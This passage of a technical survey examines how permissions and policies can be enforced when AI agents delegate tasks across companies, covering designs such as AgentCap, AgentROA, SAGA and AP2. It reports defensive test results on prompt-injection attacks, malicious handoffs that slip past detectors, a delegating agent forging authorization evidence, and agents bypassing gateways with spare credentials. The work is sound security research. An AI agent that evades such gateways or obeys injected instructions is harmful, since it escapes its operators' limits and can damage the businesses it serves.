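When an agent delegates a token, the action and resource have to stay the same, so the system never has to decide whether one action is narrower than another. An agent passes on less authority by delegating only some of its tokens. The operations agent could delegate its token for the slow-query log and keep its token for restarts. But if its log token covers every log on the server, the agent can't narrow that token to one log for the contractor, which a macaroon would allow.

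The gateway verifies the chain from the latest token back to the first, without relying on an earlier decision that the chain was valid. At each hop it checks the signature, compares the token's limits with those of its parent, and makes sure that nobody has revoked the permission. It then verifies the original token against the key of the policy engine that issued it. Checking a three-level chain took a median of 0.15 milliseconds.

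In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in another session. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4, which newer OpenAI models have since replaced, attacks succeeded in 33.2% of cases without AgentCap and in none with it, while completion of ordinary tasks fell by 7.2 points. That result is due largely to other parts of the system, such as a check that the recipient of a payment comes from a trusted source.

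AgentCap has the same organizational limit as *Bounded Agents*. One policy engine issues the original tokens, and all tool calls go through one gateway. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently administered agents to future work.

### The NTNU experiment with four agents

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes an experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) that tested handoffs in actual A2A messages. The experiment used a fictional healthcare claim with four parties. A reimbursement client starts the request. A patient agent writes the authorization, including the treatment, the beneficiary and the maximum amount. A hospital agent validates the claim, and an insurance agent decides whether to pay.

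The team ran the same claim in four configurations, each adding one layer to the previous one:

| Configuration | Layer added | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | None, ordinary A2A | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | Signed information about the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the original authorization and the path so far | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
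| C3 | A new signature on the request at every hop | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The insurance agent needs both the signature on the request (C2) and the authorization evidence (C3). The signature proves that the hospital's agent sent the request, but not that the patient's agent approved the amount. The authorization evidence covers the amount but doesn't identify the sender of the current message. The insurance agent refuses the claim if the two disagree.

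The team then tried 15 attacks or faults, and the system rejected 14 of them:

- **Sender and message:** It caught a false sender and changes to the request's text, the caller information and the protected metadata.
- **Authorization:** It caught changes to the amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment and permitted action.
- **Path and time:** It caught an unauthorized agent in the path, a changed destination, a repeated request, reused authorization evidence and expired evidence.

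It also accepted all 400 legitimate runs and rejected 500 attack runs, made up of five attacks repeated 100 times each. These results show that the checks behave consistently, but they don't measure how often the system would catch a new attack.

The verifier accepted the fifteenth condition, in which the team added permission to approve reimbursements to the scope that the patient's agent passed to the hospital's agent. The verifier checked that the right agents appeared in the right order and that the path ended at the insurer, but it didn't compare each agent's scope with the next agent's. The test covered only the path check. In a complete message, an outsider could not have made this change without the key that protects the evidence.

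In an experiment outside the 15, the hospital's agent had that key, as it is meant to under the design. The design protects the authorization evidence with a keyed hash, and everyone who creates or checks the evidence shares the same key. The hospital's agent raised an authorization's limit from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000. It then recomputed the hash with the shared key, added its usual entry to the path and signed the new request with its own key. The request passed all of the insurance agent's checks.

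The cryptography worked correctly, but a valid hash proved only that someone with the key had produced the evidence, and the hospital's agent had the key too. Macaroons avoid this problem by keeping the root key with the issuing server, and Biscuit does so by letting verifiers check signatures that they can't create. Donno and colleagues suggest similar remedies, including keeping the original signer's signature through the whole chain. For the retailer, the lesson is to ask both whether a vendor verifies authorizations and who holds the key that can produce them.

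The added processing time is small compared with the seconds a language model may take. But the 5.11 milliseconds don't include network time, and the slowest 5% of runs took more than 13 milliseconds. The experiment also used a fixed path that all four parties knew in advance, whereas the retailer's agent doesn't know that the vendor will call the contractor.

### Comparing scopes across companies

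A verifier can detect a wider scope only if it has information on how the two permissions relate. Slides from the IETF OAuth group (2021) give an example from GitHub, where the scope `repo` includes everything `repo:status` allows and more. A verifier that compares only the names would treat the two as unrelated and stop an agent from exchanging `repo` for `repo:status`, even though the exchange reduces the agent's authority.

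*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) lets a client describe a permission in structured fields instead of a single word. The retailer could request the action "read" on a named log server. If two requests have the same type, a program could compare their lists of actions and servers. The editors' slides proposed leaving the comparison rules to whoever defines each type, because general rules would have to make assumptions about how every service works.

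The standard also has no common way to publish what a type means. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes machine-readable descriptions of types, so that clients no longer need private agreements to learn what they mean. That would help the vendor's agent write a correct request to the contractor, but somebody would still have to decide which of the contractor's permissions corresponds to "diagnose the slow checkout". *AI Identity* points out that OAuth has no mapping between its scopes and the skills that agents offer.

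Even a single administrator can get the categories wrong. In *Bounded Agents*, all the attacks that got through in Agent Security Bench used two data-export tools that were labeled "write" in the test instead of "send outside". An existing rule would have blocked these attacks if the tools had been labeled correctly.

Macaroons and Biscuit avoid much of the problem because each new condition applies in addition to the old ones. A new condition can't widen a permission, whatever it means, so nobody has to compare two scopes. But the server that finally handles the request must understand every condition. Under the macaroon rules, it must refuse a request if it can't confirm a caveat, so a caveat it doesn't understand makes the token unusable but doesn't grant extra access. Birgisson and colleagues recommend a shared library of common caveats, such as expiry times and network addresses.

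But no added condition can turn permission to read the vendor's logs into permission to read the contractor's tables. The database agent needs a separate grant for the orders table from someone entitled to give it. Companies that work together regularly could agree in advance on a short list of matching permissions. Doing this for every agent with a public card would be much harder.

### Turning a task into permissions

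A token can limit the vendor's agent to certain services, a time window and a sum of money, but it has no field for the retailer's condition "if that is safe". Surapani and colleagues list semantic gaps like this one among the features that distinguish delegation between agents from older access control.

AgentCap makes the agent choose a purpose, such as paying a bill, from a fixed list, and permits each tool only for certain purposes. But a manipulated model can choose a false purpose. *Bounded Agents* is safer because the person or system that starts the session declares the task in advance. But in its test with inserted calls, 14 of the 18 successful attacks used the same type of action as the user's real task. If the task involves creating one calendar event, the action type doesn't distinguish the attacker's event from the user's.

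Another approach is to compare the text of each handoff with the original request. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) does this in a system for US government agencies, using a list of suspicious words and a small language model that looks for contradictions. Training on 190 examples raised the share of malicious handoffs the model caught from 1.7% to 88.3%. When the attacker carefully reworded the instructions, detection fell to 13% (three of 23).

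Patil argues that no fixed procedure can classify every such instruction correctly unless people write their instructions in a formal language. The argument is an analogy with a theorem about computer programs, not a proof, but the test results support its conclusion. Patil's system therefore also limits the permitted calls and outputs, using checks that don't depend on interpreting the request. The retailer should likewise treat a comparison of texts as an extra warning and set firm limits that a server can check. If a restart could be unsafe, the token should not permit it, even though the agent may then have to ask for permission.

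### Authority that no token narrows

A narrower token doesn't reduce the authority the receiver already has. *Bounded Agents* and AgentCap solve this problem inside one system by sending every tool call through their gateway and leaving the agent no other way to act. In the retailer's chain, only the vendor can restrict its operations agent this way, and only the contractor can restrict the database agent.

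## Can the receiving side's gateway enforce the sender's policy?

The hosting vendor's gateway can enforce the retailer's policy if the vendor sets it up that way. It receives the `restart_service` call that never reaches the retailer's gateway, so it can refuse the call. In a federated arrangement, the two companies' gateways cooperate. The sender's gateway attaches a signed policy to the task. The receiver's gateway checks its own agent's tool calls against that policy and returns evidence of its decisions to the sender. The main published designs are drafts and research papers, and none reports a trial between separate companies.

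### The restart request at two gateways

Suppose the retailer wants the vendor to find out why checkout is slow, but not to restart anything. With two cooperating gateways, the request would go like this:

1. The on-call agent sends its usual message, "find out why checkout is slow and fix it if that is safe", to the retailer's gateway.
2. The retailer's gateway adds a policy that permits only reading logs and tables until 3 a.m. It signs the policy together with a hash of the message, so nobody can attach the policy to a different request.
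3. The gateway obtains a token that the vendor accepts, for example through identity chaining, and forwards everything.
4. The vendor's gateway verifies the signature with the retailer's public key, which it already holds. It confirms that this customer may ask for a diagnosis and stores the policy under the new task's identifier.
5. The vendor's agent asks to read the server logs. The retailer's policy and the vendor's own rules both permit this, so the gateway forwards the call.
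6. The agent requests `restart_service` for checkout. The vendor's rules permit it but the retailer's policy doesn't, so the gateway refuses.
7. The agent reports the slow query and recommends a restart. The vendor's gateway returns a signed list of its decisions, including the refusal.

The agent can therefore do only what the vendor and the task both permit, which is the limit V ∩ T from the earlier calculation.

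Step 6 works only if the vendor's gateway can match the call to its task, which is difficult when one agent process serves many customers at once. The vendor could open a separate session for each task, with an identifier that the agent can't change.

The gateway also needs a rule for which calls count as a restart. Deploying new code usually restarts a service too, so a policy that forbids only `restart_service` could still allow a deployment that interrupts the service. A list of permitted actions avoids this mistake because the gateway blocks everything else.

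When the vendor's agent messages the database contractor, the vendor's gateway has to pass the retailer's policy to the contractor's gateway. If the contractor doesn't have a gateway, the vendor's gateway must either block the message or let the work continue without the policy.

### Sticky policies

In 2002, IBM researchers Günter Karjoth, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner applied a similar idea to personal data. They proposed that the rules a customer has agreed to should stay attached to the customer's data when it moves between companies. Such rules are called "sticky policies". A customer record might carry the conditions "use for billing only" and "delete after 30 days".

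A signature can show that nobody has changed the conditions. But once the recipient's software has decrypted the record, only the recipient can stop its marketing department from using it. In 2003, Marco Casassa Mont, Siani Pearson and Pete Bramhall of HP proposed encrypting the data and having a trusted third party release the key only to recipients that accept the conditions. The third party can refuse a company it distrusts, and it logs who accepted which conditions, but it can't take the data back after it releases the key.

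The retailer is in a weaker position than the owner of encrypted data, who can withhold the key. The retailer has no key to withhold, because the vendor's agent already has a credential for restarts. The attached policy is therefore only an instruction to the vendor's gateway, and the vendor decides whether its gateway enforces it.

### What the gateways have to exchange

*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) describes an architecture with a gateway, a policy authority and a credential issuer in each trust domain. The calling agent gives a gateway its token and states its intended action. The gateway exchanges the token for a narrower one that the other domain accepts, and sends it on with a description of the task. The gateway and the receiving service check that nobody has revoked the credentials, and the domains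 record evidence of the transaction.

The receiving service must also be able to inspect the whole chain of callers, with each step signed. It could then apply a rule such as "user A may not reach this resource through agents B and C", which ordinary token exchange doesn't allow.

The framework doesn't make the vendor apply the retailer's policy. Each domain enforces its own policy on incoming requests, and King and colleagues don't standardize policy languages. The vendor's gateway would receive the purpose of the retailer's request, but the vendor would decide how much that purpose limits its agent.

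*Deployment Scenarios and Gap Analysis for AI Agent Gateway* (Dunbar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sponsoring institution that has to check the bank records of a company and its key staff before the company sells shares to the public. The records are spread across many banks in the UnionPay payment network. Each bank might run its own gateway, and so might UnionPay. A bank's gateway would release records only for a recognized sponsor with a valid authorization and an approved purpose.

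For this to work, the gateways have to share which agents are available, pass on authorizations in a form the recipient can verify, and produce audit records that match. Dunbar and colleagues found no standard for such exchanges, which they consider the most significant interoperability gap in their analysis. They also conclude that no gateway can enforce policy beyond its own domain.

In this design, the receiving gateway evaluates the evidence using its own policy and its own trusted keys, rather than accepting the sending gateway's "allow" as proof that an action is authorized. The evidence covers one exact action, so permission to restart checkout would not cover restarting the payment service. This protects the vendor if someone takes over the retailer's gateway.

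Copying a single-use permission between gateways can also let an agent use it twice. If a task moves to a different gateway before its permission for one restart is used, and both gateways have a copy, each could allow a restart. Dunbar and colleagues want the old gateway to stop accepting the permission before the new one starts accepting it. None of the mechanisms they reviewed guarantees this between independently run gateways.

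### Signed envelopes in AgentROA

*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) proposes a format that the retailer's gateway could use for its policy. The design borrows from internet routing, where a signed record states which network may announce a block of addresses, and other networks' routers can check that record.

AgentROA's signed envelope lists what an agent may do, in entries such as `mcp:vendor-ops.query_logs`. It also includes an expiry time, a maximum number of handoffs, a hash of the governing policy and, optionally, a spending ceiling. At each handoff, the delegating agent signs a statement that names the recipient, lists its permissions and includes a hash of the previous link in the delegation chain. Michalak calls this statement an attestation, but it is only evidence of the delegation and doesn't show which software is running.

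The receiving agent presents the whole chain to a "Border Gateway", which runs in a separate process that the agent can't influence. The gateway verifies the signatures and hashes, checks that no handoff widened the permissions, and checks that the last set of permissions includes the requested action. If the retailer's chain permits only `query_logs`, the vendor's Border Gateway refuses `restart_service`. The gateway signs a receipt whether it permits or refuses a call, and stores the receipt before forwarding a permitted call.

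A handoff cannot widen the permissions, so a retailer that wants to allow a restart would have to include restarts in the on-call agent's own envelope. It would then need a separate rule in its tool gateway to stop the on-call agent from restarting checkout directly.

The published verification algorithm also does not always enforce the draft's rule that budgets never rise. If one handoff leaves out the spending ceiling, the algorithm discards the earlier ceiling, and the next handoff can declare any amount. A careful developer could easily fix this by carrying the earlier ceiling forward.

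Handoffs between companies are the least developed part. The envelope has a yes-or-no field for whether they are allowed, but the verification algorithm doesn't check it, and Michalak leaves any further terms between the companies out of scope. The vendor's gateway also needs an up-to-date hash of the retailer's policy, because it must reject any envelope issued before the policy last changed.

### Contact rules in SAGA

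In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system that controls which agents may contact each other. Users register their agents with a central service called the Provider. The owner of a receiving agent writes a contact policy, which might give any email agent at a certain company up to ten one-time keys. When an agent requests contact, the Provider checks the policy and gives it one key. The two agents use the key to derive a shared secret, and the receiving agent issues a token with an expiry time and a limit on requests. After that, they communicate directly.

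The vendor could use SAGA to accept messages from the retailer's on-call agent but not from its marketing agent. However, SAGA doesn't check which tools the vendor's agent uses after accepting a message. The contact policy also belongs to the vendor, so it doesn't include the retailer's ban on restarts.

In the team's tests, SAGA blocked seven of eight kinds of malicious agent, including those with expired tokens, stolen tokens and copied identities. The eighth had a valid token and could communicate until the token expired or reached its request limit. SAGA added an estimated 0.165 seconds to each of three ordinary tasks, less than 0.6% of the time the fastest one took.

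These results depend on an honest Provider. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, show that a compromised Provider can admit users without verifying them, ignore a request to deactivate an agent, or hand out extra keys. They built a version that spreads each decision over several servers and tolerates some malicious ones, but its throughput on the most common requests was only about 1% of the original's. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95% of the original throughput, and having agents send the Provider test requests kept about 85%, but these two methods only detect misbehavior and don't prevent it.

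SAGA could serve the retailer and the vendor if both trusted the same Provider. Syros and colleagues leave the protocol for connecting separate Providers to future work.

### Narrowing across a supply chain in InterSAGE

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts limiting an agent before anyone gives it a task. The developer declares everything the agent may ever do, and the operator selects a subset. A registry checks the selection and signs it into an identity card, which also identifies the developer, the code, the operator and the deployment.

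When two agents meet, software called a kernel, which holds an agent's private key, verifies the other agent's card. The session then gets these permissions:

S_session = S_policy ∩ (S_A ∩ S_B)

S_A and S_B are the limits on the two agents' cards, and S_policy contains any further restrictions the receiving agent imposes. A mistake in S_policy can't add a permission that is missing from either card.

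As in the earlier calculation, a session between the retailer's and the vendor's agents would permit only reading logs. The vendor's agent and the contractor's agent have no permissions in common, so their session would permit nothing. The vendor could add table permissions to its agent's card, but the card would then grant more than that agent needs for its own work.

InterSAGE also lets an agent create a child agent with a narrower card. The child always belongs to the same tenant (customer or organization) as its parent, so this chain can't extend from the retailer to the vendor. Each company boundary needs a new session, calculated from the two agents on either side, so the retailer's limits would not reach the contractor.

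The five designs have reached different stages:

| Design | What is signed | Who checks it | What has been tested | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust framework by King and colleagues | Credentials and each step in the chain of callers | Gateways and the receiving service | No results reported | Individual draft with an expiry date of September 16, 2026 |
| Gap analysis by Dunbar and colleagues | Evidence for one exact action, as a proposal | The receiving gateway | No system to test | Individual draft from August 2026, with its security section still "TBD" |
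| AgentROA | Envelope, handoffs and receipts | The Border Gateway | No results reported | Individual draft, expired in October 2026 |
| SAGA | Agents' contact details and one-time keys | The Provider and both agents | Eight attack models and three tasks | Research paper with public code |
| InterSAGE | Identity cards, skills, sessions and action logs | Registry, kernels and other agents | Benchmarks deferred to later papers | Positioning paper |

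A company that wants to build on AgentROA should also look into licensing, because IETF (2026) lists a patent disclosure from Nivalto, Michalak's company, on the draft.

### What attestation of a gateway proves

The retailer might reasonably want more than the vendor's word that it runs the agreed gateway. Attestation could provide signed evidence, typically in these steps:

1. The retailer sends a fresh random number, so that the vendor can't replay an old answer.
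2. A security chip or protected part of the processor, which has recorded a hash of the gateway's software, signs the hash and the random number. The hardware's manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
3. The retailer verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed version.

The hash can also cover the gateway's configuration. If the protected environment creates the gateway's signing key and never releases it, the retailer can link later decisions to the attested software.

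None of this shows that the vendor's agent has to use the gateway. The agent may have a second credential for the checkout server, or the vendor may run another copy of the agent without a gateway. The attestation would be genuine in both cases, and the gateway's records would show no restart.

Michalak lists this kind of bypass as a threat and describes four places to put a gateway:

| Placement | Calls it can check | Calls it misses |
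|---|---|---|
| In front of certain tool servers | Calls to those servers | Shell commands and direct connections elsewhere |
| Between services | Calls from one service to another | Actions within a single service |
| At the exit from the agent's environment | All outgoing network calls | Actions that stay inside |
| In front of one protected system | All agent requests to that system | Requests to other systems |

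An AgentROA receipt can have a field for the gateway's placement, and Michalak recommends that recipients check it. But the vendor's own gateway fills in this field, so it doesn't prove that the other routes are closed.

To prove that every restart goes through the gateway, the vendor would have to show that the restart service accepts commands only from it, and that nobody can bypass the gateway by issuing another credential or using an administrator's console. This requires evidence about the restart service and the people who manage it. Attesting the gateway is still useful because it rules out a modified version that ignores the retailer's policy.

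The retailer could also run tests, much as the auditing agents designed by Laws and colleagues do with SAGA's Provider. With the vendor's consent, it could request a forbidden restart of a dummy service. If the restart goes through, something is wrong, but if it doesn't, the retailer has learned only that the tested route is closed.

### Shared semantics or opaque agents

Dunbar and colleagues accept that one agent calling a known partner may not need a gateway. Their argument for gateways is about scale. UnionPay has thousands of participating institutions, and they can't all negotiate custom rules and audit formats with each other. A common way to state who is asking, for what purpose and with whose authorization would let each institution connect once. For the retailer's policy to work, the companies also need to agree on what "restart" means. Otherwise the vendor's gateway can verify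 the signature but can't apply the rule.

A2A's designers took the opposite approach and made agents opaque to each other. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents this opacity as a way to protect private data and intellectual property. A list of the vendor's tool calls could reveal how it diagnoses faults, which products it uses and which subcontractors it hires. Shared tool names would also prevent the vendor from renaming or replacing a tool without breaking its customers' policies.

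However, the vendor's gateway can check tool calls without showing them to the other company. It can read the calls inside the vendor's own systems and return only a message such as "restart of checkout refused". Dunbar and colleagues want gateways to show each partner only what it needs, because descriptions of an agent's capabilities can reveal a company's internal functions.

Some exposure is unavoidable, because even that short answer reveals to the retailer what the vendor's agent tried to do. The most promising compromise is probably a short list of effects, such as reading data, changing data, restarting a service and involving another company. The vendor would map its tools to these effects privately and could replace a tool without telling the retailer.

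A trial with at least three independent companies could show which side is right. The companies would handle the same set of incidents in two ways. In one, the receiving gateways would enforce the sender's policy using a shared list of effects. In the other, the agents would stay opaque, and the companies would rely on contracts and on limits at the protected servers. The trial should measure:

- how many forbidden actions take place, including those that bypass a gateway
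- how many incidents the agents resolve
- how much staff time it takes to connect a new partner and to update the mappings when tools change
- how much an outside expert can learn about the vendor's methods from the returned evidence

The case for shared semantics would be strong if the gateways prevented many more forbidden actions and the expert learned little. If most forbidden actions bypassed the gateways, or each new partner needed weeks of work, it would be better to leave the agents opaque and put the limits on the servers.

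## Can the resource itself check the whole chain?

However many agents pass the retailer's task along, a restart ends as a command to the restart service, and a new index ends as a command to the database. A check at the resource covers every route to it, including a forgotten credential and a console with no gateway in front of it. Anderson put the reference monitor there in 1972 for the same reason. But the check needs enough information about the request, and only the resource's operator can install the check.

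### Whose resource is it?

| Resource | Who runs its access check | How the retailer can get the chain checked |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's metrics, settings and customer accounts | Retailer | Change its own servers |
| Server logs, restart service, deployment system | Hosting vendor | Persuade the vendor |
| Orders table | Database contractor | Ask the vendor to persuade the contractor |
| Money in the retailer's account | Bank and card network | Use a payment method that supports signed limits |

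The retailer has the most to lose from a bad change to the orders table, because the table holds its customers' orders. But the contractor runs the server that accepts or rejects the change, and the retailer has no contract with the contractor.

The retailer could do some of these checks itself. For example, it could keep the orders database in its own cloud account and let the contractor's agent read tables and add indexes, but not delete anything. The database would then enforce the retailer's rule on every agent, no matter who sent it. But the retailer would have to run the database and manage the accounts, which is much of the work it pays the other companies to do.

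### An authorization for one task

A restart service usually checks whether the caller's account is on a list of accounts allowed to request restarts. To check the whole chain, it would also need the name of the person who authorized the work, the names of the agents that passed it on, the task, the exact action and its target, and an expiry time. The authorization should also name a cryptographic key, so that someone who copies the authorization can't use it without holding that key.

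In its August 2026 post, AGNTCY sketches such an object for an engineer, Alex, who approves the restart of a service called `payments-api`.

| Field | Content in the example | What the restart service could check |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The server that issued the authorization | Whether the vendor trusts that server |
| `sub` | Alex | Whether Alex may order this restart |
| `act` | The acting agent, with the earlier agent nested inside | Whether the vendor accepts both agents |
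| `a2a` | The identifiers of the A2A task and its context | Whether the task is still open |
| `authorization_details` | The action "restart", a server address and `payments-api` | Whether the command matches exactly |
| `exp` | 30 minutes after the agent asked for approval | Whether the authorization has expired |
| `cnf` | A fingerprint of a public key | Whether the caller holds the matching private key |

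The object is only an illustration, and AGNTCY's identity service does not issue it today. A working group is still specifying its format and validation rules, including whether an agent may use one authorization twice. AGNTCY's existing software enforces what the post calls standing authority, a list of tools an agent may use for any task.

Some of the checks in the table would need more information than the object contains. The task identifier is only a label, so the restart service would have to find out elsewhere whether the task is still open. The nested `act` field comes from the token exchange standard. Under that standard, earlier agents are listed for information only, so a new rule would have to let the server refuse a request because of them. Like other tokens, the object also has no field for a condition such as "if that is safe".

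If the vendor's restart service required this object from every caller, the operations agent's general account would no longer be enough to restart checkout. Scheduled maintenance would need its own authorization, in the name of an engineer at the vendor. The agent must not be able to issue that authorization to itself, or it could relabel a customer's job as maintenance.

### Kerberos and the list of accepted intermediaries

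Windows networks have had a simpler check of this kind since 2012. They use Kerberos, a sign-on system in which a central server issues tickets that programs present to each other. For instance, when an employee opens a webmail page, the web server has to fetch her messages from a mail server. It can use her ticket to the web server to get a second ticket, which lets it contact the mail server in her name.

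Microsoft's *Kerberos constrained delegation overview* describes a change in who controls this step. Originally, a domain administrator listed the back-end services that the web server could contact for users. The mail server's administrators could not find out which front ends could contact it for users, although an attacker who took over one of those front ends might reach the mail server too. Under the newer resource-based constrained delegation, the mail server's own administrator names the front ends that may act for users there, which can include front ends in other domains.

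Since 2019, Microsoft's Active Directory has required this form of delegation when the two services belong to different forests (separately run groups of domains), according to Red Hat's *Using resource-based constrained delegation in IdM*. So the idea works at scale across administrative boundaries, at least where both sides use Kerberos and have connected their systems.

The vendor's restart service could keep a similar list and accept customers' requests only through the operations agent. But such a list doesn't specify tasks or individual actions, so an accepted intermediary can do anything the user is allowed to do.

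Kerberos tickets also carry a marker that would be useful for agents, showing whether the user proved her identity with her own credentials or a service merely asserted it. When the on-call agent acts at two in the morning, the head of operations is asleep, so the marker would show only that a service asserted her identity. The vendor could accept that for reading logs and refuse it for restarts.

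### Signed limits on payments

Payment companies are working on a fuller check, since every purchase needs somebody to release the money. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, the buyer's limits travel in signed documents called mandates. Suppose the head of operations wants an agent to buy up to $500 of extra server capacity if the shop gets busy overnight. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would handle it like this:

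1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the order and one for the payment. They contain the limits, the agent's public key and an expiry time, which should be as short as the task allows.
2. The head of operations reads and approves the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must not depend on a language model. She can then go to bed.
3. The agent chooses the capacity, and the seller signs the final order. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, each tied to that order by a hash.
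4. The seller checks the order against the limits in the open order mandate.
5. The credential provider, which holds the retailer's payment details, checks the payment mandates in the same way before it releases a payment credential.
6. The seller's payment processor confirms that the credential is for this order.

A company has to perform these checks with ordinary code, even if it uses a language model for the rest of its role. A manipulated agent could still sign a closed mandate for $5,000, but the credential provider would have to refuse it. The buyer's limit therefore reaches a party that can withhold the money, whereas the retailer can't arrange an equivalent safeguard for restarts.

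The mandates don't yet cover longer chains. Under AP2, one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but this is outside the scope of the current version. If the vendor's agent bought the capacity from another cloud company with the vendor's money, the retailer's mandate would not limit that purchase.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with marketplaces. A buyer's mandate may name only the marketplace, while hidden sellers behind it supply the goods and set the price. The team listed 48 threats to the protocol and rated eight of them as high. It found no complete public deployment to examine, so it demonstrated all eight on its own test system.

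One of the eight is especially relevant to agents. An attacker who manipulates the product data or tool results that an agent reads before signing can get it to produce a valid mandate for something the buyer never wanted. Every signature is correct, and the credential provider has no reason to refuse as long as the purchase stays within the limits. Tight limits therefore matter more than strong signatures. A mandate for "up to $500 from this seller" protects the retailer better than one for "whatever capacity we need".

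Mistakes in the checking code can weaken the limits too. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* that AP2's Python code compares sellers by their identifiers only if both identifiers are filled in, and otherwise compares their names and websites. A different seller with the same name and website then passes, unless some later payment system catches it.

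The card industry is at an earlier stage. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely share what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments.

### Services that accept only a broad key

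Many services, however, can't read a mandate or a task-bound authorization. They accept an API key, and anyone with the key can do everything it permits. Agents are usually given that key, a practice that *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls "authorization by exposure". The paper cites an audit of 17,022 add-on skills for agents, which found credential leaks in 520 of them.

Their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) leaves the service as it is and gives its key to a custodian, a separate program that the agent can't read. The agent proposes one operation, and the custodian supplies a random number that works only once. The person with authority over the key reviews the operation on a trusted device, which signs the value

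β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

Here o is the description of the operation, r is the random number, H is a hash function and ‖ joins the pieces. The label marks what the signature is for. The description states the action, its target and limits, who may carry it out and how many times, and when the permission expires.

The custodian recomputes β from the description it received and verifies the signature. If anyone has changed "restart checkout" to "delete checkout", the two values differ and the custodian refuses. If they match, it calls the service with the real key and returns only the result to the agent. The signing device also supplies a key that opens the custodian's encrypted store, so a thief who copies the store gets nothing usable.

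Yu and colleagues prove that the protocol has six of the seven security properties they define. The seventh, protecting the key in the custodian's memory while an operation is running, requires special hardware. They also rated ten other arrangements and found that none both kept reusable secrets from the agent and tied each use to an operation that a user had approved. The protocol adds less than a millisecond of computing time per call, not counting the time a person needs to read the request.

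For the slow checkout, the vendor would move the restart key from its operations agent to a custodian and cancel any other copies. Because the key belongs to the vendor, the vendor would also have to register the retailer's head of operations as an authorized signer. SUDP allows standing permissions for repeated low-risk actions, so nobody would have to approve each log query. A restart should probably need a new signature every time.

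The custodian is still a gateway, so anyone with another valid key can bypass it. It is best seen as a way to do the checking for a service that can't do it itself.

### Checking at the moment of the effect

An authorization can be genuine but out of date. For example, the vendor's agent might start work at 2:00 and try to restart checkout at 2:12, after the retailer banned restarts at 2:10 because a sale had begun. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) treats everything an agent produces as a proposal until one central service accepts it. At that moment, the service compares the rules and facts behind the proposal with the current ones. The agent has to start again from the current state if a relevant rule or fact has changed, but not if the change is unrelated.

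Salas tested the design with recorded proposals from a language model and measured what happened when agents had a way around the central service.

| Arrangement | Commands approved | Effects that occurred | Bypasses detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effects go through the central service | 18 | 18 | None to detect |
| Some agents hold direct credentials | 18 | 26 | 0 |
| The same, with a comparison against an independent journal | 18 | 26 | 8 |

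In both arrangements with direct credentials, the central service's records were consistent but did not include the eight extra effects, because these had never passed through it. Only the journal at the affected system exposed them, between 61 and 130 milliseconds after they happened. By then, a customer would already have lost the contents of a cart. The test ran on one computer and assumed that the journal was complete.

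Salas also tried local gateways for cases where a central check is impossible. Each gateway kept a copy of the rules and approved actions itself. Under normal conditions, they approved 60 actions with no errors. When one clock was further off than the design allowed, a gateway that relied on time alone let an action through about 26 milliseconds too early. After most of the coordinating servers failed, the system stayed safe but missed its half-second deadline for recovery. Salas recommends central approval wherever every route can pass through it, and local approval only for actions that can't be checked centrally.

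For a chain of companies, this favors the party that runs the affected system. The vendor's restart service can approve every restart itself, even though no single place could approve everything in the chain. In *ZeroGate*, Wang (2026) tested signed passes that each permit one exact request. All 4,800 writes to a cloud storage service succeeded, and the stored files matched the approved ones. Like Dunbar and colleagues, Wang notes that someone could use the same pass twice at separate gateways. A restart service could prevent this by keeping one record of used passes.

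### The resource's owner does not know the task

The contractor's database receives a command to add an index to the orders table but not the reason for it, so an administrator can't write a rule that allows useful indexes and forbids useless ones. A check at the resource can verify that the right person authorized the action, but not that the action makes sense.

Some of the context can be put into a form that a server can test. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, store the relationships between people, agents and resources as a graph, and allow an agent to use a resource only if it belongs to both of these sets:

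- agents connected by an unbroken chain of delegations to a person who may use the resource
- agents with an active session in the part of the organization that contains the resource

In the retailer's case, the head of operations is allowed to order restarts. She delegates to the on-call agent for the night, and the on-call agent delegates to the vendor's agent. If the vendor's agent also has a session for the checkout incident, it can restart checkout. When the incident closes, its session ends and it loses access, even though its identity and credentials have not changed. Each delegation can have its own conditions, such as an expiry time. The method only adds access for agents, so the rules for people do not change.

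This is probably the most natural way to check a whole chain, and it suits a company whose agents all work under one administrator. Ibrahim and Li assume such a central trust domain. The vendor's restart service would need current facts about the retailer's staff and incidents, and the contractor's database would need the same from both other companies. Each company would have to share more about its internal affairs than A2A was designed to reveal. The graph also shows only that the agent is working on the incident, so the agent could still restart checkout for a bad reason.

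### Permitted calls that add up to harm

Even at a single resource, a series of permitted requests can produce a result that nobody authorized. Jiang and colleagues give an example from the Machine Payments Protocol, which lets programs pay for web services. A service records a charge, but its reply gets lost. The client resends the request, as it should, and the service records a second charge, even though no single step breaks the protocol's rules.

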